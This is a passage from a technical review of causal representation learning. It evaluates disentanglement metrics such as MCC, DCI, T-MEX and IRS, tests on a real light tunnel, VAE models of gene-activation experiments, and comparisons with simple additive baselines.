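| $Z_1+Z_2$ and $Z_1-Z_2$ | 0.71, 0.63 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $Z_1$ and pure noise | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.82 | 1, 0.01 |

The codes in the second row are equally mixed in both cases, but correlation between the factors raises their MCC to nearly 1. Joshi and colleagues derive the general formula. If each code adds $\varepsilon$ times the other factor, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and the factors have correlation $\rho$, each matched correlation is

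$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}},$$

which approaches 1 as $\rho$ does. The third row shows that MCC can also fall. Its codes are the ones that ordinary encoders favour in this example, and correlation makes them look worse.

$R^2$ is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the factors, so it suits theorems that identify the codes up to an affine map, but it can't establish claim 3. Scoring one code at a time doesn't help much, since a code that copies only the lamp still has an $R^2$ of 0.64 on the shadow. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless recommend $R^2$ for correlated factors. This is reasonable for testing whether the codes together contain the factors, but not for testing which code contains which factor.

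In the last row, DCI is misleading in both cases. With independent factors, it gives a perfect score to a model that has lost the shadow entirely, because a factor that no code predicts has no weight in the average. DCI's separate informativeness score would reveal the loss. With correlated factors, it gives a score of almost zero even though the first code exactly copies the lamp's position, because that code also helps predict the shadow.

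*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) also objects to DCI's use of entropy. With 11 true factors, a code that captures one factor well and the others equally poorly can score just 0.6. By our calculation, this happens when the main factor has 80% of the importance and the others have 2% each. A code split three to one between two of four factors is much more mixed but scores almost the same.

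*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review, calls DCI the best all-round choice when computed with random forests, partly because it handles dead codes and mixtures of continuous and categorical factors. When Träuble and colleagues strengthened the correlation between two factors, the standard scores showed no clear trend. When they scored only those two factors, DCI alone tracked the entanglement. A correlated pair is therefore worth scoring separately, so that the other factors don't hide its entanglement.

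Another remedy is to train on correlated data but compute the scores on uncorrelated samples, as in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022). This requires a simulator, or an experimenter who can place the shadow somewhere the lamp would not cast it. The encoder must then also handle images unlike those it was trained on.

Small samples can also inflate MCC, because it uses the best matching between codes and factors, and some correlations will be high by chance. For $m$ random codes and $n$ labelled pictures, Joshi and colleagues estimate that MCC is at least about $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ when there are many more codes than factors. This gives 0.48 for 10 codes and 20 pictures, and they report an observed score of 0.83 for pure noise at the same ratio of codes to pictures. They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of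 pictures. But this rule doesn't follow from their formula, which gives only 0.13 for 64 codes and 500 pictures, a ratio above a tenth. Their other recommendation, to score random codes on the same labelled pictures and report the result as a baseline, is better.

### Codes as measuring devices

A good thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity, even in a place where hot days are usually humid. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to codes. Its *measurement model* lists the true factors that each code should depend on. A code *exclusively measures* a factor if it depends on that factor alone.

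To check this, they test for every code $z_j$ and every factor $v_i$ whether

$$z_j\;\perp\;v_i\;\big|\;v_{\setminus i},$$

which means that the code is independent of the factor once all other factors are held fixed. Take the mixed code $Z_2+0.5Z_1$ from the table. Among pictures with the shadow in the same place, this code still varies with the lamp, so a good test rejects independence. An exact copy of $Z_2$ would not vary at all. Correlation between lamp and shadow doesn't affect the conclusion, because the comparison is between pictures with the same shadow.

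The results go into a table $\hat W$, with a 1 wherever the test found dependence and a 0 elsewhere. A second table, $V$, contains the dependences that the measurement model predicts. The T-MEX score (for test-based measurement exclusivity) is the number of entries on which the two tables disagree:

$$\text{T-MEX}=\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\big(V_{ij}\neq\hat W_{ij}\big).$$

Even perfect codes will sometimes get a score above 0, because statistical tests make mistakes. Suppose each test finds a false dependence with probability at most $\alpha$ and detects a real one with probability at least $\beta$. With $N$ factors, $M$ codes and $\|V\|_1$ predicted dependences, a correct model has an expected score of at most

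$$\alpha\,(MN-\|V\|_1)+(1-\beta)\,\|V\|_1.$$

Checking whether two codes each measure one of two factors takes four tests, two of which should find a dependence and two of which should not. At $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.9$, the bound on the expected score is $0.05\times2+0.1\times2=0.3$. If the second code also contained some of the lamp's position, and the test detected this 90% of the time, the expected score would rise to about 1.15.

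Yao and colleagues state the bound for tests on separate samples and recommend correcting for multiple testing if all tests share one sample. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real leaks harder to detect.

#### What the tests can miss

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that no valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence on a continuous factor. The test they use checks whether a variable's average changes, so it could miss a leak that affects only the spread. T-MEX also counts leaks without measuring their size, so even a trivial leak counts as a mismatch if there are enough pictures to detect it. A low score from a small sample is weak evidence of a match, because a serious leak can go undetected when there are too few pictures.

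Another problem arises when some factors determine others exactly. In CausalVAE's simulated pendulum scene, the positions of the lamp and pendulum determine the shadow. Among pictures with the same lamp and pendulum positions, the shadow doesn't vary, so no test can detect that a shadow code depends on it. T-MEX would then count a mismatch against a perfect code. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this redundancy with an electrical circuit, where current and resistance determine voltage. They tested T-MEX and other scores on correlated factors, missing factors, extra codes and random codes, and every score failed at least one of the four tests. They constructed their codes by formula and did not study how often trained encoders produce such failures.

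### Three encoders and 2,400 ant classifiers

Yao and colleagues first tried T-MEX on a simulation with five variables, including a hidden confounder that affects both a treatment and its outcome. Estimating the average treatment effect (ATE), the average change in the outcome caused by changing the treatment, requires adjusting for this confounder. The encoder had to recover the confounder from data that mixed it with two other hidden variables.

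The table compares three encoders. A was fully trained, and B was stopped after 51 training steps. C is a corrupted version of A, made by adding 0.2 times one of the other hidden variables to A's output and subtracting 0.1 times the other. The values are averages over 50 data sets of 4,096 samples each.

| Encoder | T-MEX | $R^2$, confounder | $R^2$, second variable | $R^2$, third variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
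| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C, corrupted | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

C is the encoder whose code contains the other two variables by construction, and T-MEX detected both leaks in all 50 data sets. $R^2$ alone might favor C over A, because C's code predicts the confounder almost as well as A's and the other two variables much less well. A's T-MEX score is close to the expected bound of 0.1 for tests that never miss a real dependence. T-MEX also tracked the error in the estimated treatment effect, although three encoders are too few to establish a general relationship.

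The second study used ISTAnt, a real dataset of 44 videos of groups of three ants, from an experiment that randomly assigned a chemical exposure and recorded whether the ants groomed each other. People had labelled grooming in only some of the videos, so Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on features from a pretrained vision network to fill in the missing labels. They then tested whether a classifier's predictions depended on the exposure among observations with the same true label. If a classifier predicts more grooming in exposed ants than in unexposed ants that behave identically, it will distort the estimated effect of the exposure.

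Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller errors in the estimated effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 ($p=0.0047$). The result supports T-MEX on real video, but the $p$-value overstates the evidence because all the classifiers share the same videos and vision network. The experiment also tested predicted labels, not the codes of a VAE.

### When matching a factor is not enough

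A code that passes every test and matches its factor up to rescaling can replace the factor in some calculations but not others. Yao and colleagues call a measurement model *causally valid* for a quantity if computing that quantity from the codes gives the same answer as computing it from the true factors.

The ATE fails this condition when the codes stand for the treatment or the outcome. Moving the lamp by 1 moves the shadow by 0.8. If the lamp code is twice the lamp's position and the shadow code is minus the shadow's position, the estimated effect is $-0.8/2=-0.4$, which has the wrong size and sign. Two pictures with known positions would be enough to correct a linear rescaling like this one.

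Nonlinear rescaling is worse, because an average of rescaled values is not the rescaled average. Suppose a shadow is always 5 centimetres long without some treatment, and either 1 or 10 centimetres long with equal probability with it. The treatment raises the average length by 0.5 centimetres. If the code is the logarithm of the length, the average code is 1.61 without the treatment and 1.15 with it. The ATE computed from the code therefore has the wrong sign, even though the code increases with length and contains all the information about it. Correcting the ATE requires knowing the rescaling function, which identifiability up to rescaling does not determine. Yao and colleagues conclude that one must observe or directly supervise both the treatment and the outcome.

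Rescaling does no harm if the code represents a confounder. Adjusting for a confounder means comparing cases in which it has the same value, and rescaling doesn't change which cases those are. Several confounders can stay mixed within a block of codes, as long as the block preserves all their information. But the adjustment method must be flexible enough. Linear regression, for example, will leave some confounding in place if the code is a strongly curved function of the confounder.

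Recovering the correct causal graph from the codes doesn't establish that each code matches a real variable. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 three-variable systems in which the first code mixed two of the variables. A standard causal discovery algorithm still recovered the correct graph from the codes in 77 of the systems.

### Holding one factor fixed and changing the rest

Averages can hide rare but large errors. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, propose a score based on the worst case. Set factor $i$ to a value $a$, then set all the other factors to whatever values $b$ change the code most. Write $m(a)$ for the code's average when only factor $i$ is set, $m(a,b)$ for its average when all the factors are set, and $m$ for its overall average. The interventional robustness score is

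$$\text{IRS}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\max_b|m(a)-m(a,b)|\big]}{\max_{a,b}|m-m(a,b)|}.$$

For example, suppose the lamp and the pendulum each take the values −1, 0 and 1 independently, and a code equals the lamp's value plus half the pendulum's. With the lamp fixed, the pendulum can move the code at most 0.5 from its average for that lamp value. The code's largest distance from its overall average is 1.5, so the score is $1-0.5/1.5\approx0.67$.

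Suter and colleagues compared five kinds of VAE with ten codes each. β-TC-VAE ranked first on their robustness score (0.72) but last on a DCI-type score (0.16). DIP-VAE ranked first on the DCI-type score (0.39) and fourth on robustness (0.43). One of DIP-VAE's codes ranked in the top 18% of all 50 codes by DCI but in the bottom 4% by robustness. On average, that code was almost a linear function of an object's size, but changing the object's position or orientation could shift it considerably, which could mislead anyone using it to read off size.

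Labelled pictures are enough to estimate the score, so no one needs to perform the interventions. If some combinations of factors are more common than others, Suter and colleagues reweight the pictures to compensate. This assumes that the true factors don't cause one another, although they may share a common cause. The lamp and pendulum can satisfy this assumption, but the lamp and shadow can't, because moving the lamp also moves the shadow. The worst case also covers only combinations that appear in the data, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors.

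*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* found that two types of scores based on interventions, which should be equivalent in theory, were not strongly correlated in practice.

### A score without true factors

All the scores so far require measurements of the true factors. *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, by Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, proposes one that uses only the codes. Their independence-of-support score (IOSS) depends only on which combinations of code values occur, not how often.

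Suppose the lamp and pendulum can each take any value from −1 to 1, and every combination is possible. A plot of one against the other fills a square, even if some combinations are much rarer. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. When the first rotated code is at its maximum of 1.41, the second can only be 0, so the range of one code depends on the other. IOSS detects this dependence, which a correlation test would miss if the lamp and pendulum were independent and uniformly distributed.

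Instead of using labels, Wang and Jordan assume that the features captured by different codes don't cause one another, and that every combination of their values is possible. They prove that bounded codes with independent ranges are identifiable under suitable conditions. The bound matters because two Gaussian codes can take any pair of values, both before and after a rotation, so their ranges can't distinguish the original codes from rotated ones. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) uses a related measure of whether the codes' ranges are independent and compares it with DCI when correlations change.

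The assumption about causes rules out many of the cases where people want causal codes. Suppose the lamp's position is $Z_1$ and the shadow's position is $0.8Z_1+0.6U_2$, where $Z_1$ and the noise $U_2$ both range from −1 to 1. The possible positions of lamp and shadow then form a slanted parallelogram, so codes that perfectly match both factors fail the test. Codes that match the noise terms pass, because the possible values of those terms fill a square. Optimising IOSS would therefore favour the noise terms over the factors.

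### Testing without complete labels

Tests against true factors are easiest in simulators, but few people need them there. For example, someone who wants to certify that a code learned from medical scans matches a disease process often has no direct measurement of that process. *Measuring Disentanglement* notes that identifying every factor in a real application is very difficult and that measuring one is sometimes impossible.

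One reply is to label a small, representative subset and use it only for testing. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues with five factors, MCC usually stabilised by about 100 labelled samples, while DCI needed about 500. T-MEX produced no result for the smallest samples. It also needs labels for every factor in the same pictures, because testing whether a code responds only to one factor, such as the lamp's position, requires holding all the others fixed.

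If nobody can measure a factor, a labelled subset can't help, but researchers can still test the model's predictions about interventions left out of training. They need to know what was done, such as which gene was switched off, but not the value of any hidden factor. The model predicts how the intervention will change the data, and researchers compare that prediction with new data. This tests claim 4, that arrows among the codes predict the effects of interventions in the world, more directly than any score for how well codes match factors. In biology, researchers can run this test on gene perturbations held out of training. A laboratory device such as a light tunnel allows the same test and can also supply measured factors.

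A correct prediction is informative only if rival models would have predicted something else. For example, if a model's shadow code is mixed with the lamp's position, even testing it on a hundred held-out lamp positions may not reveal the error, but testing it with stripes painted on the floor at random positions could.

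## Trials on physical and biological systems

Most experiments supporting identifiability theorems used data simulated to meet the theorems' assumptions. Real cameras add flicker and noise, and nobody knows the equations that govern a living cell. Researchers have now tried built-in methods on data from both physical and biological systems.

### A light tunnel with five known inputs

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera behind them. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lamps and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the two filters. These inputs are the true factors, so their values are known for every picture.

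The mixing function is about as simple as a real one can be. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lamps, except in the picture's overexposed centre. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)+\beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ is positive because even crossed filters let some light through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames form a halo at the edge of the picture that reveals each angle separately. To check that all five inputs can be recovered from the pictures, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled pictures. It predicted the inputs of 500 other pictures with an $R^2$ of 0.976 on one data set and 0.914 on another.

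The tunnel differs from most simulators in its noise. The lamps flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensors add their own errors, so the same inputs give slightly different pictures each time. The filters' angles affect how strongly the flicker and the errors show up in the picture, so one can't describe the variation as noise added to a clean picture.

To find out why a method failed, Gamella and colleagues also built a synthetic copy of the tunnel. A small neural network generates an image from the five inputs, and a set of equations computes the sensor readings. The copy is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output.

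### Three methods in the tunnel

Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families, favouring methods with available code. Only CITRIS, the method for time series with recorded interventions, is a VAE. The other two train encoders without a decoder, but they rely on identifiability theorems of the same kind. The table gives scores for two of the three methods, averaged over five random seeds.

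| Method and score | Real pictures | Synthetic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC (ideal 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, graph errors (ideal 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average $R^2$ between a factor and its own codes (ideal 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, largest $R^2$ between a factor and other codes (ideal 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues (2023) learns from separate environments with one intervention each. It assumes linear causal equations with Gaussian noise, and its implementation also assumes a deterministic mixing function. Gamella and colleagues met the first assumption exactly by using software to draw the five inputs from a linear Gaussian causal model. They then shifted the average of one input at a time, and took 10,000 pictures for each of the five interventions and 10,000 with no intervention.

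Gamella and colleagues kept as many arrows in each learned graph as the true graph has, so the graph error counts each wrong arrow twice, once as a false arrow and once for the true arrow it displaced. Halving the error gives the number of wrong arrows, which is easier to interpret. Every run on the synthetic copy got one arrow wrong, while the five runs on real pictures averaged nearly four and produced very different graphs. A user without access to the true inputs could notice that disagreement, but wouldn't know how many arrows to keep.

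Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing function, perhaps because it has to detect each intervention from the pictures, which noise makes harder. That is plausible, but the neural network that draws the synthetic pictures may have smoothed away other details too. Adding noise to the synthetic pictures in small steps would be a more direct test. In early trials, the method also failed whenever the noise terms of the causal model had a nonzero mean.

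#### Shared views and time series

The multiview method, published by Yao, Xu and colleagues in 2024, compares measurements, or views, of the same scene and tries to recover the factors they share. In the tunnel, the first view was the picture, and the second combined the light source's electrical current with four light readings, all of which depend only on the three colours. The third and fourth were angle sensors, one for each filter. Comparing the picture with the second view should recover the colours, and comparing it with an angle sensor should recover that filter's angle.

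The method recovered the colours, even though different colour settings can give similar readings in the second view, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed on both angles, which looked like the easier task because each angle sensor measures its angle almost directly. The encoders for the sensors learned the angles, but the encoder for the pictures didn't. The same picture encoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.993 for the angles when Gamella and colleagues trained it with labels, so it had enough capacity. Results on the synthetic copy were no better, which makes noise an unlikely explanation.

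For CITRIS, Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 time steps. The red lamp and the first filter drifted at random, the green lamp followed the red, and the blue lamp followed the green. The second filter turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the computer also set one randomly chosen input to a random value, and CITRIS received a record of which one.

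CITRIS sorts its codes (16 here) into groups and assigns each group to a factor. On real pictures, a group explained on average only 9% of the variance of its own factor, while codes outside the right group explained up to 62% of a factor's variance. Much of the information was therefore present but in the wrong groups. Correlation between the factors can't explain this, because the test pictures used independently drawn inputs. Training for twice as long didn't help, nor did changing the number of codes or fixing which codes belonged to which factor. However, Gamella and colleagues omitted one step of the original procedure, which uses the true factors to help select models, because a real user wouldn't have those factors.

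### What a failure in the tunnel means

Results on the synthetic copy suggest that the contrastive method failed because the real pictures violate its assumptions. The multiview method and CITRIS failed on the copy as well, so training problems probably explain at least part of their failure, although Gamella and colleagues can't rule out a poor choice of architecture or too little data. They first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper and searched widely over training settings, which makes a simple programming error less likely.

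They note that software generated the causal relations among the inputs, so the tunnel tests assumptions about the mixing function, not about how real causes produce real effects. They also argue that only failure is informative, because a method that can't recover five inputs from such simple pictures will probably fail on harder data, whereas success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere. Testing one method also doesn't show how its whole family would perform, and the three tested did not include, for example, the implicit latent causal model of Brehmer and colleagues.

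No one appears to have reported a later method that recovers the five inputs from these pictures better. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same data set for a different task, predicting a light sensor's reading from the brightness of the red lamp. Li and colleagues tested their methods on the simulated scenes of *CausalVerse* because real data sets rarely include the true factors. The tunnel's data are public and include the true factors, so it is a pity that more developers haven't used them.

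### Activating genes in single cells

In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists alter chosen genes in many cells and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Such experiments provide the many real interventions that the theorems require. But the true factors, which might be groups of genes that work together, are unknown. The measurement also destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without the intervention.

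*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* introduced a VAE for data of this kind, the discrepancy-VAE, and tested it on leukaemia cells from a 2019 experiment by Norman and colleagues. They had used CRISPR activation, which raises the activity of a chosen gene. After processing, the data contained 8,907 unaltered cells and 99,590 cells in which one or two of 105 genes had been activated, with measurements of 5,000 genes per cell. The model predicts the effect of activating a gene in four steps:

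1. The encoder turns an unaltered cell into noise terms, one per code.
2. A second network assigns the activated gene to one code and chooses the size of a shift.
3. The causal layer adds the shift to that code's noise and computes all the codes.
4. The decoder turns the codes into a predicted cell.

Without pairs of cells to compare, training compares populations. For predicted cells $x,x'$ and real cells $y,y'$ with the same gene activated, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is given by

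$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $k$ is close to 1 for similar cells and close to 0 for very different ones. It is zero when the two populations have the same distribution. To predict what happens when two genes are activated together, the model applies both shifts.

The training data contained only unaltered cells and cells with one activated gene. On 112 unseen pairs of genes, the model's average $R^2$ was 0.98 across all measured genes and 0.88 across the 20 genes that changed most. The first figure overstates the model's accuracy because it compares average activity levels, which differ far more between genes than they do for one gene before and after an intervention. A version trained without the discrepancy term still scored 0.97, although its MMD on the pairs was 3.36, compared with 0.43 for the full model. Predictions for some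 pairs, such as ETS2 with DUSP9, were clearly wrong.

#### Did the arrows help?

Removing the causal layer made little difference:

| | MMD, single genes | MMD, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.324 | 0.432 |
| Without the causal layer | 0.348 | 0.427 |

The gap on unseen pairs is smaller than the standard error of 0.006. The paper suggests that the simpler version may better capture pairs whose effects aren't additive. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect a tie. The implementation uses linear causal equations and shifts, so the causal layer only multiplies the shifted noise by a fixed matrix. The decoder's first layer can absorb that matrix, so a model without arrows can make exactly the same predictions.

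The paper's theorem identifies arrows only under an assumption that excludes this case. The paper motivates the assumption with an example where the arrow between two factors can point either way, given linear equations and shifts.

The learned graph is therefore hard to take as a discovery. After reducing the model to seven codes, the researchers ran it several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. That graph had an arrow from the group containing DUSP9 to the group containing MAPK1 and ETS2, which agrees with earlier findings. But Norman and colleagues obtained those findings from the same experiment, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

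### Codes tied to biological processes

Even a perfect predictor would leave a biologist wondering what code 69 stands for. de la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, addressed this with SENA, a version of the discrepancy-VAE with a different encoder. Its first layer has one unit for each of many known biological processes, taken from a public catalogue called the Gene Ontology. The activity of process $k$ is

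$$\alpha_k=\sigma\Big(\sum_i W_{ik}M_{ik}\,x_i\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of gene $i$, $W_{ik}$ is a learned weight and $\sigma$ is an activation function. The mask $M_{ik}$ is 1 if the catalogue lists gene $i$ under process $k$, and otherwise a small number $\lambda$. A second layer combines the processes into the noise terms from which the model computes its codes.

de la Fuente and colleagues trained on the data of Norman and colleagues, again using only unaltered cells and single genes, and tested on 131 unseen pairs. The table shows average MMD, on a different scale from the earlier results.

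| Encoder | 105 codes | 35 codes | 10 codes | 5 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.60 | 1.99 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| SENA, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.58 | 1.95 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| SENA, $\lambda=0$ | 1.75 | 2.23 | 2.62 | 2.90 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, SENA predicts about as well as the original. But this mask doesn't exclude any gene from any process, because training can compensate for a factor of 0.1 by making the weight ten times larger. It only makes connections from unlisted genes slower to learn. With $\lambda=0$, each unit depends only on the genes listed for its process, and the error is 8% to 15% higher.

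To check whether the units represent the processes they are named after, de la Fuente and colleagues looked at 37 altered genes that were also measured. Units for processes that include the altered gene usually responded more than the rest, in some cases over ten times more. This is reassuring about the software but provides little evidence about biology, since a unit that takes a gene's activity as input will naturally respond when that gene is altered.

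They also compared the learned arrows with the literature. One arrow runs from a code associated with making hydrogen peroxide to a code associated with the shape of endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Hydrogen peroxide is known to stimulate the growth of these cells, but the data came from leukaemia cells. With so many processes to choose from, finding a published link for some of the arrows is not very surprising. An arrow would be more convincing if it had predicted the result of an experiment that nobody had yet done.

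Given 35 or more codes, the original model used only eight or nine of them to represent interventions, and more than half of the interventions fell on just one or two. SENA behaved similarly. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that each intervention targets a single code, and they recommend that future methods drop it. If two genes affect overlapping sets of processes, one code has to represent all of those processes. Such a code can still be useful for prediction, but it doesn't match a single process.

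### Adding up single effects

Predicting an unseen pair of interventions is impressive only if simpler methods can't do it. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with a rule that requires no learning at all. If $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the average activity levels after activating gene A and gene B, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the average in unaltered cells, the rule predicts

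$$\hat y=y^A+y^B-y^{\varnothing}$$

for the pair. On a logarithmic scale, this just adds the two separate changes.

Five of the seven were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), which are trained on very large collections of cells before they are adapted to a task. The other two were GEARS, which uses known relationships between genes, and CPA, an autoencoder. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the same experiment by Norman and colleagues, processed to give 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The deep models were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs. Over five random splits, every deep model had a higher error on the remaining pairs than the additive rule, which used no pairs.

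The rule can't predict interactions, where the effect of altering a pair of genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, so deep models could have done better here. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the models found them better than a baseline that predicts no change from unaltered cells. For unseen single genes, on other data sets, no deep model consistently beat a linear model or even the average of the training data.

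The study used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines, but the models' developers were asked to review the code, which makes unfair treatment less likely. Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. On *Systema*, a benchmark with ten data sets, simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers the related task of predicting responses in unseen groups of cells, and its comparison models include the VAE-based scGen.

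The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, and describes the question as unresolved.

None of these comparisons is known to have included the discrepancy-VAE or SENA, so they don't show that either model is worse than addition. The test is still worth running. If the discrepancy-VAE's decoder were linear, adding two shifts to the noise would add two changes to the predicted cell, and its average prediction would match the additive rule's exactly. Only the decoder's curvature lets it predict anything else. Since about 96% of the measured effects show no detectable interaction, a model could do well on unseen pairs without having learned how the genes affect one another. A fair comparison would also need to cover whole populations, which the VAEs predict but the additive rule doesn't. To extend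 the rule to populations, one could add the two average changes to every unaltered cell and compute the MMD of the result.

### Correct predictions from different codes

Predicting unseen interventions tests claim 4, that arrows among the codes predict the effects of interventions in the world. A five-factor simulation in the discrepancy-VAE paper shows why pairs of interventions are a stricter test than single ones. When the researchers deliberately assigned interventions to the wrong codes, the error on single interventions hardly changed, but the error on unseen pairs rose from 0.041 to between 0.12 and 0.18.

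Claim 3, that a code matches one true factor up to rescaling, doesn't follow from success on such a test. Suppose that one group of genes affects another, with activities $U_1:=\varepsilon_1$ and $U_2:=0.8U_1+\varepsilon_2$. Activating gene A raises $\varepsilon_1$ by 1, and activating gene B raises $\varepsilon_2$ by 1. Three models use $U_1$ as their first code but differ in the second:

| Second code | Change after A | Change after B | Change after both | Change in $U_2$ that the decoder computes after both |
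|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U_2$ | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| $U_2+0.5U_1$ | 1.3 | 1 | 2.3 | $2.3-0.5=1.8$ |
| $U_2-0.8U_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1+0.8=1.8$ |

All three models make the same predictions about cells for A, B and both together. But only the first model's second code matches the activity of the second group, and the third model has no arrow between its codes. In this linear case, then, correct predictions support the model's description of cells but not its arrows.

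Suitable nonlinear equations can rule out the third model, but soft interventions still can't rule out the second. Yet de la Fuente and colleagues say the theorem for soft interventions recovers each factor up to order and scale, which would establish claim 3.

To expose the mixed code, one would need a perfect intervention on the second group's activity. CRISPR activation doesn't provide one, because a gene's usual regulators can still affect the gene's activity. Even switching a gene off completely may not be enough. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that other genes can partly take over its role, so a perfect intervention on a gene may be only a soft intervention on the process it belongs to.

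## The costs of each approach and ways to combine them

Perfect interventions are hard to carry out in a cell, and labeling data and retraining models take time. Post-hoc methods avoid most of this work, so they suit anyone who only wants to know what a network does. Building structure into the model is worth the extra work when the question is about real-world causes, because several models can fit the data equally well and an experiment on one decoder can't show which is correct.

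| | Built-in, with labels | Built-in, with interventions | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labels for the chosen concepts | Experiments on most or all factors | Ordinary inputs, plus labels or a simulator to connect codes with true factors |
| Causal knowledge | Usually a graph or a causal ordering | Assumptions about the interventions, sometimes their targets | None |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | No |
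| Main risk | Systematic labelling mistakes, wrong arrows | Mistaking a soft intervention for a perfect one | Mistaking the decoder's behaviour for the world's |
| Suitable models | New ones | New ones | Almost any trained VAE, although discrete codes need different interventions |

The studies described so far don't establish which approach gives better answers to the same question. Roy and colleagues didn't measure any model with a causal layer. Yang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Brehmer and colleagues each compared their model with other ways of training, not with a post-hoc analysis. The closest to a direct comparison is Yang and colleagues' test of interventions on CausalVAE and ConditionVAE, but both models need the same labels, so the test doesn't show what one could have learned from an ordinary VAE.

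Narrower experiments do measure the price of particular mistakes.

### When the graph is wrong

In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) trained VAEs whose decoders receive labelled variables alongside the learned codes. They compared three ways of changing one of these variables. The deterministic method keeps all the others fixed. The undirected method resamples related variables based on their statistical association with the changed one, and the causal method updates only the variables that the changed one affects.

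The first test used images of handwritten digits in which the digit influences the foreground and background colours. The table gives the log-likelihood of the resulting colour under the true equations, so higher is better.

| Variable changed | Variable measured | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Foreground colour | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
| Foreground colour | Background colour | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |

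The causal method does well in both rows because the graph is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues then reversed every arrow in a model of digits in which stroke thickness affects brightness and brightness affects colour. With the arrows reversed, the causal method did as badly as the worse of the other two in every comparison. Changing the brightness wrongly altered the thickness and failed to alter the colour.

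Some smaller mistakes do more harm than others. *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy* (2022) trained neural networks on tabular data from a standard medical example, using graphs with one arrow added or removed. Removing an arrow made the predictions less stable, while adding one seemed to do no harm. This makes sense because a missing arrow imposes an independence that may be false, whereas training can give an unnecessary arrow a weight near zero. But training doesn't always do this, and it didn't for DEAR's false arrow from youth to gender. Someone unsure whether an arrow exists should probably include it, but someone unsure of its direction has no equally safe choice.

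Ibrahim and colleagues also measured what a graph contributes when the aim is a better classifier. They created a misleading correlation between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in a set of chest X-rays, then generated extra images to counteract it. The graph connected age, effusion and lung volume. The table gives the resulting classifier's area under the curve, in percent, for detecting effusion in unbiased data. Each figure is an average across four levels of bias, using images generated from scratch.

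| Share of labels available | No extra pictures | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

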